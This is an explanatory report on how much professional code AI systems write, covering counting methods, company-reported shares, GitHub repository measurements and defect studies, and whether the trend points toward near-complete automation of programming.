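# How much professional code AI writes, and whether the trend points to near-complete automation of programming

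## What counts as AI-written code

Programmers write software as text, called code, in languages such as Python and Java. AI systems have written a growing share of it since 2021, when GitHub, the most widely used platform for storing and sharing code, released an assistant named Copilot. These systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text, including code, and then continue or answer whatever a person types. Some software companies now publish the percentage of their code that AI writes. Google's figure for 2024 was 25%, which covered code that engineers had "reviewed and accepted". *The Pulse #113*, an issue of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, describes that condition as more interesting than the number. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a figure above 80% for May 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. Some people conclude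 from such numbers that very few programmers will soon be needed.

AI-written code is code that an AI model produced, whether or not a person then reviewed or edited it. The AI share is the percentage of new code that is AI-written, and it is meaningful only when the unit is stated. People count lines, functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a shared codebase).

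### One small change, from complaint to maintenance

Suppose an online shop's German customers complain that the order page shows dates in the American format, so that 3 April looks like 4 March. Before anyone changes the code, somebody has to decide that this complaint matters more than the forty others on the list, then choose whether the date format should follow the customer's country, the browser's language or the delivery address. A programmer then has to find where the shop's code formats dates, which in a large old system can take longer than the repair.

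The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that preserves the history of every file. The programmer opens a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared version unchanged, and changes six lines of code. They also write a test, a short program that checks whether a German customer now sees the day before the month. Saving this set of changes makes a commit. GitHub's documentation page *Commits* compares this to saving an edited file, except that each commit also has a unique identifier, a time, an author and a short message.

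The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch into the shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues discuss the change line by line while automated checks run the tests and scan for faults. A reviewer of the date fix might ask what happens to customers with no country on file. The programmer adds a second commit to handle them, the reviewer approves, and someone merges the pull request. The lines are now merged code, which means the team has accepted them into the shared code.

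Later, when the shop opens in Japan, someone has to understand the same lines and change them without breaking the German page. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by the engineer Barry Boehm in which this kind of maintenance makes up around 70% of the total cost of software. Boehm's estimate predates today's AI tools, so the proportion may have changed. Still, typing the six lines was a small part of the job, and the AI share measures only who typed them.

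### Autocomplete, assistants and agents

AI tools first helped programmers type code and later helped with other parts of programming. The oldest kind, autocomplete, displays a guess at the next few words or lines, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Chat came next, letting a programmer describe a problem in plain language and get back code or advice. Both are coding assistants, tools that suggest code while a person writes.

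A coding agent takes a whole task, then writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, describe the mechanism as a loop:

1. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the task description to the language model.
2. The model replies, often with a request to use a tool: search the files, edit one, run the tests.
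3. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking a person for permission, and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model's reply marks the task as complete.

Given the date complaint, an agent could find the formatting code, edit it, write the test, run it, read the error message, try again and open the pull request. The programmer would first see the change when reviewing it. *Agentic Education* (2026), a paper on teaching people to use Anthropic's agent Claude Code, describes this as a move from driver to reviewer. It adds that the categories are converging, since Copilot and the code editor Cursor both now have agent modes. According to Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer from mid-2026, most of the move to agents happened in the preceding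 twelve to eighteen months.

An outsider who searches public repositories will find some of the code written by AI agents but almost none of the code written with assistants. Agents often leave their names in commits and branches, and their settings in files. An accepted suggestion from an assistant looks the same as typed text, and Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from the repository whether anyone used an assistant. Counts from inside the tools can miss the agents' work instead. GitHub explains in *Lines of Code metrics* that Copilot's agent edits files without a "suggest then accept" step, so the company records those edits as lines added and deleted and leaves them out of the total for lines suggested. A manager who tracked only suggestions could see AI use appear to fall while agents took over the coding.

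### The fraction behind every AI share

The share of code written by AI depends on what counts as AI-written and what total it is divided by. Either choice can change the result substantially.

A count of AI-written code may include everything a tool suggested, or only what a person accepted, what the team merged, or what is still there months later. Anthropic's analytics page for Claude Code offers several of these measures. One is the number of lines users accepted, including any they later deleted. Another is the number of merged lines, which Anthropic finds by matching each pull request against Claude Code sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it. This count leaves out blank lines, lone brackets, automatically generated files, and code that a developer has rewritten by more than 20%. Anthropic calls these merged figures deliberately conservative. But the same page also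 gives the percentage of pull requests "with" Claude Code, which includes any pull request with at least one AI-written line.

That 20% rule is a convention, and other people draw the line elsewhere. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025) surveyed 111 developers for *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, and 23.4% said they never label AI-generated code. One reason was that they had modified the code heavily. Counts that rely on such labels will miss that code, even though a model wrote the first draft.

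Counting only the code that survives can give results that depend on the method of analysis. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and compared how long agent and human code stayed unmodified, using many defensible methods. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, stayed unmodified longer than human code under nearly every method, though the size of the gap varied. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated each line as independent, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis found that people or tools modified Devin's lines sooner than human lines. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 versions found this, no more than chance would produce.

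The choice of denominator causes at least as much confusion. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues at Google (2026) reported in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* that autocomplete supplied 28.7% of the characters entering the company's code over four weeks of March 2025, or 70.6% when pasted text is left out of the total. Together, these percentages imply that nearly 60% of the characters were pasted. An earlier Google figure of 50%, from Chandra and Tabachnyk's *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024), also left out pasted text, so comparing it with the 28.7% would suggest a steep fall when the share had actually risen to 70.6%.

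The AI share also depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a blog post from autumn 2025, estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams and nearer 50% across the company, but that the company-wide figure would rise towards 90% if it included useful scripts that people run once and throw away. Other claims cover existing code as well as new code. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI had generated 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories, according to Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Making Coders Obsolete?*. Taken literally, that figure includes code written long before these tools existed, so the AI share of new code would have to be much higher.

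AI's share of the same code will usually be higher when measured in lines than in commits, because AI-assisted commits tend to be larger. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agents on GitHub, found that AI-assisted commits add more lines, in more files, than human commits do. The largest size class was almost twice as common among these commits as among human ones.

An invented week at the online shop combines these effects. One team and its AI tools write 20,000 lines of code. People type 2,000 of them, all of which are merged. AI writes the other 18,000, of which 12,000 are throwaway scripts and experiments. The programmers accept the remaining 6,000 into their working copies of the shop's code, but rewrite half of them before merging, so only 3,000 of the AI's lines are merged. The team merges 25 pull requests that week, 10 large ones by agents and 15 small ones by people.

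| What the team counts | AI-written | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines, throwaway scripts included | 18,000 | 20,000 | 90% |
| Merged lines | 3,000 | 5,000 | 60% |
| Merged pull requests | 10 | 25 | 40% |

All three shares are correct. Dividing 6,000 accepted lines by 5,000 merged lines gives a fourth, 120%. Span's *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines* (2026), a help page from a firm that sells such measurements, says results above 100% are normal because the two counts come from different stages of the work. If the company's other teams merged 15,000 lines that week, 1,000 of them from AI, the company as a whole could report 20%.

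### Code, tasks and labour

A perfect measure of the AI share would still leave two other quantities unknown. One is the share of programming tasks that AI can do acceptably, including everything from questioning a customer's request to finding out why a site went down. The other is the share of programmers' labour that AI replaces, meaning the paid hours that employers no longer need.

Public debate often moves from how much code AI writes to what will happen to programming jobs. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months. The headline also mentioned big implications for software jobs. Four weeks later, in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, Munis (2026) reported Cherny's view that software engineers could go extinct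 within the year. Platformer, a technology newsletter, contrasted Cherny's view with that of James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, who argued that technology has become better at automating tasks but not jobs. A commentator for the London School of Economics (LSE) thought it a mistake to infer models' effect on work directly from what they can do.

The confusion also misleads people who doubt the AI figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By Amodei's account, quoted in the Redwood Research post, people later thought events had refuted the prediction because Anthropic had not dismissed 90% of its engineers. But a prediction about lines of code can fail or succeed without anyone losing a job. (Redwood Research thought it had failed on its own terms, since the company-wide share was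 nearer half.)

Amodei later distinguished several stages of automation in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He called AI writing 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", and said that writing 100% is a large step beyond it. AI then does 90% of the end-to-end tasks of software engineering, including setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos, and later all of today's tasks. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only at the end of this progression. Amodei expects the industry to pass through all of these stages quickly. Patel objected that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines in a sense, so a count of lines is a poor measure of productivity, and Amodei agreed.

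Near-complete automation of programming lies close to the far end of that range. It means that AI does almost all the work of making software, so employers would lose little by having no human programmers. This definition follows Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting in Planned Obsolescence. She counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary. Her test measures the loss from removing the people, which can be total however much the machines contribute. In her farming example, tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but without human labour the yield would be zero. Similarly, AI could write 99% of a company's lines of code, and the company would still stop functioning without its programmers.

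The argument from today's figures to near-complete automation therefore needs several steps:

1. The AI share of new code is rising along an S-curve, the path of slow start, rapid climb and levelling off that the logistic function describes.
2. The curve will level off at or near 100%.
3. Once AI writes nearly all the code, it will also be able to do nearly all the other tasks of making software, or will be soon afterwards.
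4. Once AI can do nearly all those tasks, employers will lose little by having no programmers.

Figures for the share of code that AI writes are direct evidence of how that share is rising and where it might level off. They are much weaker evidence of whether AI can do engineers' other tasks, and almost no evidence of what employers will do. Even Amodei expects that if AI did every task software engineers do today, they would first find new, higher-level work managing it, and demand for them would collapse only later.

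## What companies report about their own code

### Google

Google has probably published its AI share more regularly than any other large company. Sundar Pichai (2024), the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives a figure of around 30% for 2025. By October 2025 the share was nearly half, according to Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi (Alphabet, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). In April 2026 Pichai put it at 75%. Both of his figures are for AI-generated code that engineers approve.

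Google seems not to have updated that figure since. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) gave investors no AI share, but described a Chrome browser team that was on track to finish a two-year project in three months, with AI models restructuring the code. On 21 October, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still relied on the April figure. A day later, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reported Pichai's view that the percentage is no longer relevant, and that Google now tracks productivity and quality. That may be sensible management, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether Google's AI share has since stalled at, say, 80% or climbed to 98%.

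Neither Pichai nor Ashkenazi specified whether they meant lines, characters or pull requests. The best clue is a measurement by Google's own engineers. Tabachnyk and colleagues measured a 28.7% share for autocomplete in March 2025, close to the 30% Pichai was giving at about that time. If Pichai had left out pasted text, as Chandra and Tabachnyk did, his figure should have been far higher, so the executives' count probably includes at least some pasted text. The engineers' formula ignores pasted whole files and any paste of 1,000 characters or more, so counting every paste would give a lower share still. The match could also be a coincidence, since the 28.7% covers only autocomplete and Google's engineers already had other AI tools.

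Google probably didn't use that formula to calculate the 75%. The formula counts only accepted suggestions, and Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that by April 2026 the company's engineers were increasingly directing agents. Google presumably counts the agents' code some other way. That change in counting could explain part of the rise since autumn 2025, though probably not most of it.

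Some of the growth in autocomplete came from making the tool more convenient, without making the model better at programming. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe a system that stores recent suggestions and reuses them when the programmer keeps typing what the model predicted. Programmers saw more suggestions and accepted a larger proportion of them, and the fraction of code written by AI rose by 41%, which would turn a share of 20% into about 28%. In a separate two-week experiment with more than 2,500 engineers in each group, sending the model more relevant pieces of the surrounding code raised the fraction by another 11%.

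The share of code that AI writes also depends on the mix of work. Pichai's example in April 2026 was a complex code migration (moving existing software to a new language, library or system). He said agents and engineers together finished it six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls claims of this sort "pretty impossible to fact-check". Migrations often involve a lot of repetitive rewriting, so a company's AI share can jump when it gives them to agents, even if people still write much of the code for new products.

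### Anthropic

The share of code written by AI rose faster at Anthropic than at Google. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic says it counted lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude.

Anthropic's leaders have also given a looser estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. A footnote in *When AI builds itself* explains this and gives two reasons why the stricter figure may be too low:

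- The system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps, so it misses some lines that Claude wrote.
- The lines it does not attribute to Claude include some that no person wrote by hand. Ordinary programs generate them automatically, as they did long before language models existed.

To see how much these corrections could matter, suppose a company merges 1,000 lines and attributes 820 of them to Claude. Of the other 180, Claude wrote 30 that the system missed, an ordinary program generated 60, and people wrote 90. The measured AI share is 82%. Adding the missed lines raises it to 85%, and then excluding the automatically generated lines from the total raises it to about 90%. Anthropic does not give the size of either correction, so the fifth of its code not attributed to Claude is only an upper limit on what people write by hand.

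The total amount of code also grew. The number of lines merged per engineer per day was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Because output grew so much, people may still write as many lines as before, even if their share of the code is small.

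Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because line counts don't measure quality. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since other research has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

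Some of the extra code comes from work that probably nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years. Fixes like these raise AI's share of the code and the number of lines per engineer, but they replace very little human programming. Anthropic also says it does not reward people for how many lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the total.

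### Amodei's forecast of 90%

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI between February 2025 and May 2026 is harder to establish, partly because it became the test of a forecast. In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He added, more tentatively, that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all the code. He expected programmers still to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He did not say whose code he meant.

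Six months later, the forecast had clearly failed as a prediction about the whole industry. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared it with figures that large companies had published, more than 25% at Google and around 30% at Microsoft. The Google figure was almost a year old by then, but even the "nearly half" that Ashkenazi announced a month later was far below 90%.

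Amodei maintained that the forecast had held up at Anthropic. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. About a month later he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". News articles then reported the 90% as a figure for the whole company.

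In Redwood Research's post on the question, Ryan Greenblatt charitably read Amodei's forecast as being about Anthropic alone. Greenblatt counted any code of a kind that Anthropic's employees write or might have written, such as new web pages for viewing experiments, even if nobody would have bothered to write it without AI. The count excluded code that models produce during their own training, data that AI generates for training, and probably scripts that nobody merges. By these rules, AI wrote only around 50% of the code across the company, so the forecast had not come true.

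The 50% figure is an informed guess based on Amodei's public remarks, private conversations with Anthropic employees and other sources. Greenblatt did not have the company's own counts. Employees could evidently be mistaken too, since one told a conference that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, which Greenblatt concluded was false.

Amodei's range of three to six months suggests a median of about four and a half, with perhaps a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six. Greenblatt thought nine to fifteen months was more likely, which would mean between December 2025 and June 2026. Later figures fit that estimate fairly well. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share between 70% and 90%, according to Nolan, although Cherny put it at "pretty much 100%". In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic's stricter count was more than 80%, and the lines it misses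 could bring the true share to 90% or leave it a little short. Amodei was therefore wrong about the date by a factor of two or more, even for his own company, but roughly right about where the share was heading.

Greenblatt objected more to the lack of a clear correction than to the missed date. Greenblatt advised readers not to put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks about such numbers, because Amodei had an incentive to suggest that the prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. Greenblatt also asked Anthropic to publish the figure in an official document and explain how the company measured it. *When AI builds itself* meets much of this request, since it states the unit and the main omissions.

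Amodei has since made a broader forecast that goes beyond writing code. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish.

### Microsoft, Snap and OpenAI

Microsoft's figure comes from a conversation in April 2025, when Nadella told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in Microsoft's repositories was "probably all written by software". He also mentioned "some of our projects", so it is unclear whether the percentage covers all of the company's code or only those projects. ITPro reported that AI had written around 30% of Microsoft's code, while Jacobs applied the 20% to 30% to some projects only. "Software" could also include conventional code generators as well as AI. The remark is good evidence that Microsoft used AI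 for a substantial minority of its code in early 2025, but it is too vague to use as a precise data point in a trend.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, announced in April 2026 that AI generates at least 65% of its new code, according to Jacobs. Snap's main business is advertising, so it has less reason than Google or Anthropic to promote AI coding tools. Nolan reports that Salesforce has given a figure similar to Microsoft's 30%.

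For OpenAI, Nolan cites only one employee, a researcher who posts under the name Roon and wrote that AI did 100% of their coding: "I don't write code anymore". Individuals at Anthropic were saying the same that month, when a company spokesperson put the share as low as 70%. Such statements tend to come from enthusiasts and cannot be treated as company-wide figures.

### Meta's targets and Microsoft's forecast

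Meta's percentages are goals for its staff, though they often appear next to the measurements above. According to Jacobs, internal documents show that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups in the last quarter of 2025. For the first half of 2026, some teams had a target of 65% of engineers using AI to write more than 75% of their committed code.

The 2026 target combines a share of people with a share of code, which makes it easy to misread. Semafor, reporting Google's 75%, wrote that Meta was aiming for similar levels. But a team could meet Meta's target with AI writing about 49% of its code. This would happen if every engineer wrote the same amount of code, 65% of them just passed the 75% mark, and the rest used no AI (0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875). The 2025 target is an even looser measure of how much code AI writes, since an agent can assist with a change while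 a person writes most of it. Neither target shows what share of Meta's code AI actually wrote.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted around the time of Nadella's remark that AI would generate 95% of code by 2030. Google's rise from about 30% to 75% in a single year makes that forecast look cautious for the leading companies. But the last stretch from 75% to 95% is harder to judge. Growth on an S-curve slows near the end, and the code that AI has not yet taken over may be the code it handles worst. Scott's forecast could also be about right for the software industry as a whole, even if a few companies reach 95% years earlier.

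### How reliable the figures are

The table gives the reported shares in order of date, without targets, forecasts or claims about individuals.

| Date | Company | AI share | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | over 25% | new code that engineers accept | Pichai |
| before February 2025 | Anthropic | low single digits | merged code | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | "maybe 20%, 30%" | code in repositories, perhaps only some projects | ITPro |
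| 2025 | Google | around 30% | new code | Kanchwala |
| autumn 2025 | Anthropic | about 50% | merged lines, an outsider's estimate | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Google | nearly 50% | "all code" | Alphabet |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% | the whole company, no unit given | Nolan |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | new code that engineers approve | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | Snap | at least 65% | new code | Jacobs |
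| May 2026 | Anthropic | over 80% | merged lines attributed to Claude | Anthropic |

Companies are in the best position to know how much of their code AI writes. Tabachnyk and colleagues mention that Google records its engineers' edits down to the keystroke. Google can therefore tell accepted suggestions from typed text, which outsiders usually cannot do.

But companies choose which numbers to release, and most of these companies benefit from high ones. Google sells access to its Gemini models, Microsoft sells Copilot, and Anthropic sells Claude Code. Pichai announced the 75% at Cloud Next, Google's conference for its cloud customers, and Ashkenazi mentioned "nearly half" when an analyst asked where Alphabet could find savings. A company that sells no coding tools may still want investors to think it is efficient, and a company with a low share of AI-written code has little reason to announce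 it. The published figures are therefore probably higher than those of a typical software company.

Company policy can also raise the share of code that AI writes. Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews, according to Jacobs, and Meta's targets put similar pressure on its engineers. Greenblatt suggests that staff at an AI company may use its product as much as possible, both to learn how to get the most from it and to test it. The AI still wrote the code in all these cases, but a person might have written some of it just as quickly, and companies without such policies may take longer to reach the same share.

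Other policies probably hold the share down. Google's engineers mostly use the company's own models, though some staff at its research lab, Google DeepMind, are allowed to use Claude Code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* suggests that Google allowed this because it had not yet built a real alternative. If so, engineers elsewhere in Google may have used AI for less of their code in April 2026 than they could have with the best available tools.

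Few of the companies explain how they count. Google's engineers published a formula, but only for autocomplete. Anthropic describes what it counts and what it leaves out, but doesn't release the underlying counts. The others gave a percentage and little else. A difference of ten percentage points between two companies may therefore reflect only different methods, as may a difference between statements by two people at the same company.

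The evidence that the share is rising is much stronger than the evidence for any single figure. A company that exaggerated by the same amount every year would still report the right direction, and only a drastic change of method could turn a flat share into Google's rise from 25% to 75% in eighteen months. Greenblatt is a sceptic, but his estimate for Anthropic also shows a rise. Even at 50%, the share had grown more than tenfold since February.

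These companies may not be typical of the industry. The Pragmatic Engineer assumed in 2024 that Google was ahead of its competitors in building AI into its engineering because it had invested so much in the technology. Nolan found that many software companies outside the leading AI laboratories reported much lower figures. According to EconoTimes, the share of code that AI writes across the whole industry has not been measured.

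## Measurements in GitHub repositories

Outsiders cannot check what companies report about their own code, but anyone can examine public code on GitHub. Some researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of code. Others search for traces that AI tools leave, such as a commit message that names Claude as co-author. A classifier can detect code that a programmer accepted from autocomplete or pasted from a chat window, but it makes mistakes. Traces are stronger evidence that AI took part, but many tools don't leave any.

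### A classifier trained on Python functions

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. They used human and AI versions of the same functions so that the classifier would learn differences in how the code was written rather than what it was for. The human versions were about 4,000 functions, some from code written in 2018, before capable models existed, and some from collections of programming problems with hand-written solutions. One language model then described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from that description alone. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

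The classifier scored an AUC of 0.964 on functions held out of its training data. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing would score 0.5.

The classifier still makes errors, so the researchers corrected their totals. If it flags a proportion *d* of all functions, *t* of the AI-written functions in the test set and *f* of the human-written ones, the estimated AI share is (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). With invented values of 34%, 90% and 10%, the estimated share is (34 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 30%.

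The correction works only if the error rates on test functions also hold for ordinary code written years later. If programmers' habits had changed since 2018 so that the classifier wrongly flagged 15% of recent human functions instead of 10%, the same 34% would mean an AI share of about 25%. Such drift probably did not distort the results much, because the estimated share was about zero in 2020 and jumped soon after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, whereas a gradual change in human style would have produced a gradual rise.

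People's edits to AI-generated code probably bias the estimate downwards. The classifier was trained on unedited model output, which programmers often rework. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared functions and files that developers had labelled as AI-generated with older human code from the same projects. Most differences in size and structure were tiny, and the paper suggests that developers' revisions may be the reason. The classifier could therefore miss many heavily edited functions, and the correction would not make up for this because its test functions were also unedited.

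### What the classifier found

The *Science* version of *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and attributes 29% of Python functions in the United States to AI. The share was about 5% in 2022, according to *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, a summary from IT:U, the university where one of the researchers works. The 29% figure is for the last quarter of 2024, although the abstract uses the word "currently." Coding agents were still rare then, so the figure mostly reflects autocomplete and chat.

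The shares were lower in other countries, at 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The researchers took locations from developers' GitHub profiles. In the preprint they analysed all the US developers they could find but only 2,000 per year in each of the other countries. The Chinese figure is the least certain, because many Chinese programmers use a rival platform, Gitee, and those on GitHub may not be typical.

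AI wrote 37% of the code of less experienced developers and 27% of the code of experienced ones, but only the experienced developers measurably gained from it. The researchers compared each developer's output in quarters of heavier and lighter AI use, allowing for trends that affected everybody, and estimated that AI had raised quarterly commits by 3.6%.

If AI wrote 29% of the functions and output rose by only 3.6%, most of its code replaced code that people would otherwise have written. But the output estimate is less certain than the share. The preprint put the share at 30.1%, close to the later figure, but the gain at 2.4%, which then grew by half. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their design is not the best for establishing cause and effect. Developers may use AI more in quarters when they have more code to write, which would exaggerate the gain. But counting commits could understate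 it, since *Agentic Much?* found that commits made with agents' help tend to be larger.

### The traces that agents leave

Agents leave traces in several places, including their own GitHub accounts, signatures in commit messages and configuration files, and searching for only one of these can miss nearly all agent commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) combined several methods in a census of 180 million repositories. *The Invisible Agent Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the agents' own accounts identified only 3.3% of the agent commits in that census, while signatures in commit messages identified about 96%.

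The result also depends on whether researchers count commits or pull requests. The census found 814,522 pull requests from Codex, OpenAI's agent, but only 843 commits, so counting only commits would make Codex look almost unused. For Claude Code, it found 850,157 commits and 5,137 pull requests. Vaughan attributes the Codex figures to merging, which usually squashes Codex's commits into one and erases the labels on the individual commits.

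Some agents leave almost no public traces. Amplifying's *Who Owns The Agents*, part of an index that tracks agents on public GitHub, notes that Codex's marker stopped appearing in pull requests in November 2025. Two Amazon tools, Q Developer and Kiro, do not sign public pull requests, and Amplifying could attribute only 40 pull requests a week to Amazon. Agents that run inside a code editor often work under the developer's name, so their commits look like the developer's (Amplifying, 2026).

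Configuration files reveal some of this hidden use. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed some trace of agents by mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that 41.2% of the projects with an agent's configuration file had no commits labeled as an agent's work. Either the agents wrote unlabeled code or people set them up and hardly used them. Adoption was more than twice as high among newer projects.

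Style may eventually help identify AI-written code that isn't labelled as such. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) used 41 features, such as the form of the commit messages, to identify which of five agents had written each of 33,580 pull requests. The method reached an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. But every pull request came from an agent, so the result does not show that the method could tell an agent from a person.

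### GitHub's count of pull requests

GitHub has the most complete data on its own platform and publishes a yearly report, most recently *Octoverse* (2026). Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. That is roughly 3.7 million a day. People and agents together merged an average of 3.5 million a day over the whole year to September.

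Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the share rose in every month GitHub measured. GitHub dates the acceleration to around June and attributes it to better models, wider use of agent tools and more agents running on remote computers, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

GitHub counted only agents that it could detect, so the true share of pull requests that agents started is probably higher than 40%. But this doesn't mean that AI wrote at least 40% of the code, because a person may have rewritten much of an agent's draft before anyone merged it. On the other hand, the pull requests that agents started are probably larger, since 87% of them changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest. GitHub's count also leaves out the autocomplete suggestions that Daniotti and colleagues tried to catch. The 29% for 2024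 and the 40% for 2026 therefore measure different things, and the difference between them doesn't show a trend.

Many pull requests are also never merged into the software. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports merge rates from 91.5% for Claude Code to 43.3% for Jules, Google's agent. A high merge rate may be weak evidence of quality, because an agent can merge its own work without human review.

GitHub also has a commercial interest in the figure, which came out on the day it launched a new Copilot system at its developer conference (Constantin, *GitHub Universe*, 2026), so an outside measurement is useful. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found traces of coding agents on 32.5% of a sample of public pull requests in late September. In June, the same index had found them on 17.4% of the 7,998 most recent pull requests (Amplifying, *Coding Agents*).

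Amplifying's figure is lower than GitHub's, but it almost doubled in about three months, so it supports the evidence of a steep rise. Part of the gap probably comes from private repositories, which GitHub's totals generally include and Amplifying cannot see. GitHub can probably also detect agents that leave no public mark. Amplifying's counts of individual agents are less reliable than its sample, since some of its larger estimates can vary by 30% to 40% between runs.

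### Defects and later changes

A high AI share would mean much less if people soon had to repair or replace most AI-written code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* on 302,579 commits that carried the marks of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The commits came from 6,299 public repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). For each commit, they ran automatic fault-finding programs on the code before and after the change, then checked whether each new issue remained in the latest version.

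About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue, with rates ranging from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. The faulty commits contained 484,366 issues, an average of 17 to 18 each. Most issues (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Another 6.0% could make a program fail, and 4.7% concerned security. In one Intel software project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The program crashed when it reached that line, and it took a person three weeks to fix it.

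At the time of the study, 22.7% of the issues were still in the code. The figure was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. This suggests that if developers do not remove an issue within a few months, they tend to leave it there. Developers did not necessarily fix the other 77% deliberately, since an issue also disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the surrounding code for another reason. When the researchers checked a sample of the issues by hand, about one in seven turned out to be a false alarm.

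The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. Liu and colleagues did not run the same test on human commits. People also introduce security issues, and anyone who writes a lot of new code will probably add more than they remove. The study therefore shows that AI leaves defects in real software, but not that it leaves more than people do.

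Mao and colleagues searched for comments in which developers said that AI had produced the code, and found 12,749 commits with such comments. They compared the labelled code with human code of similar length from the same project, written during a stable period before the first sign of AI use there.

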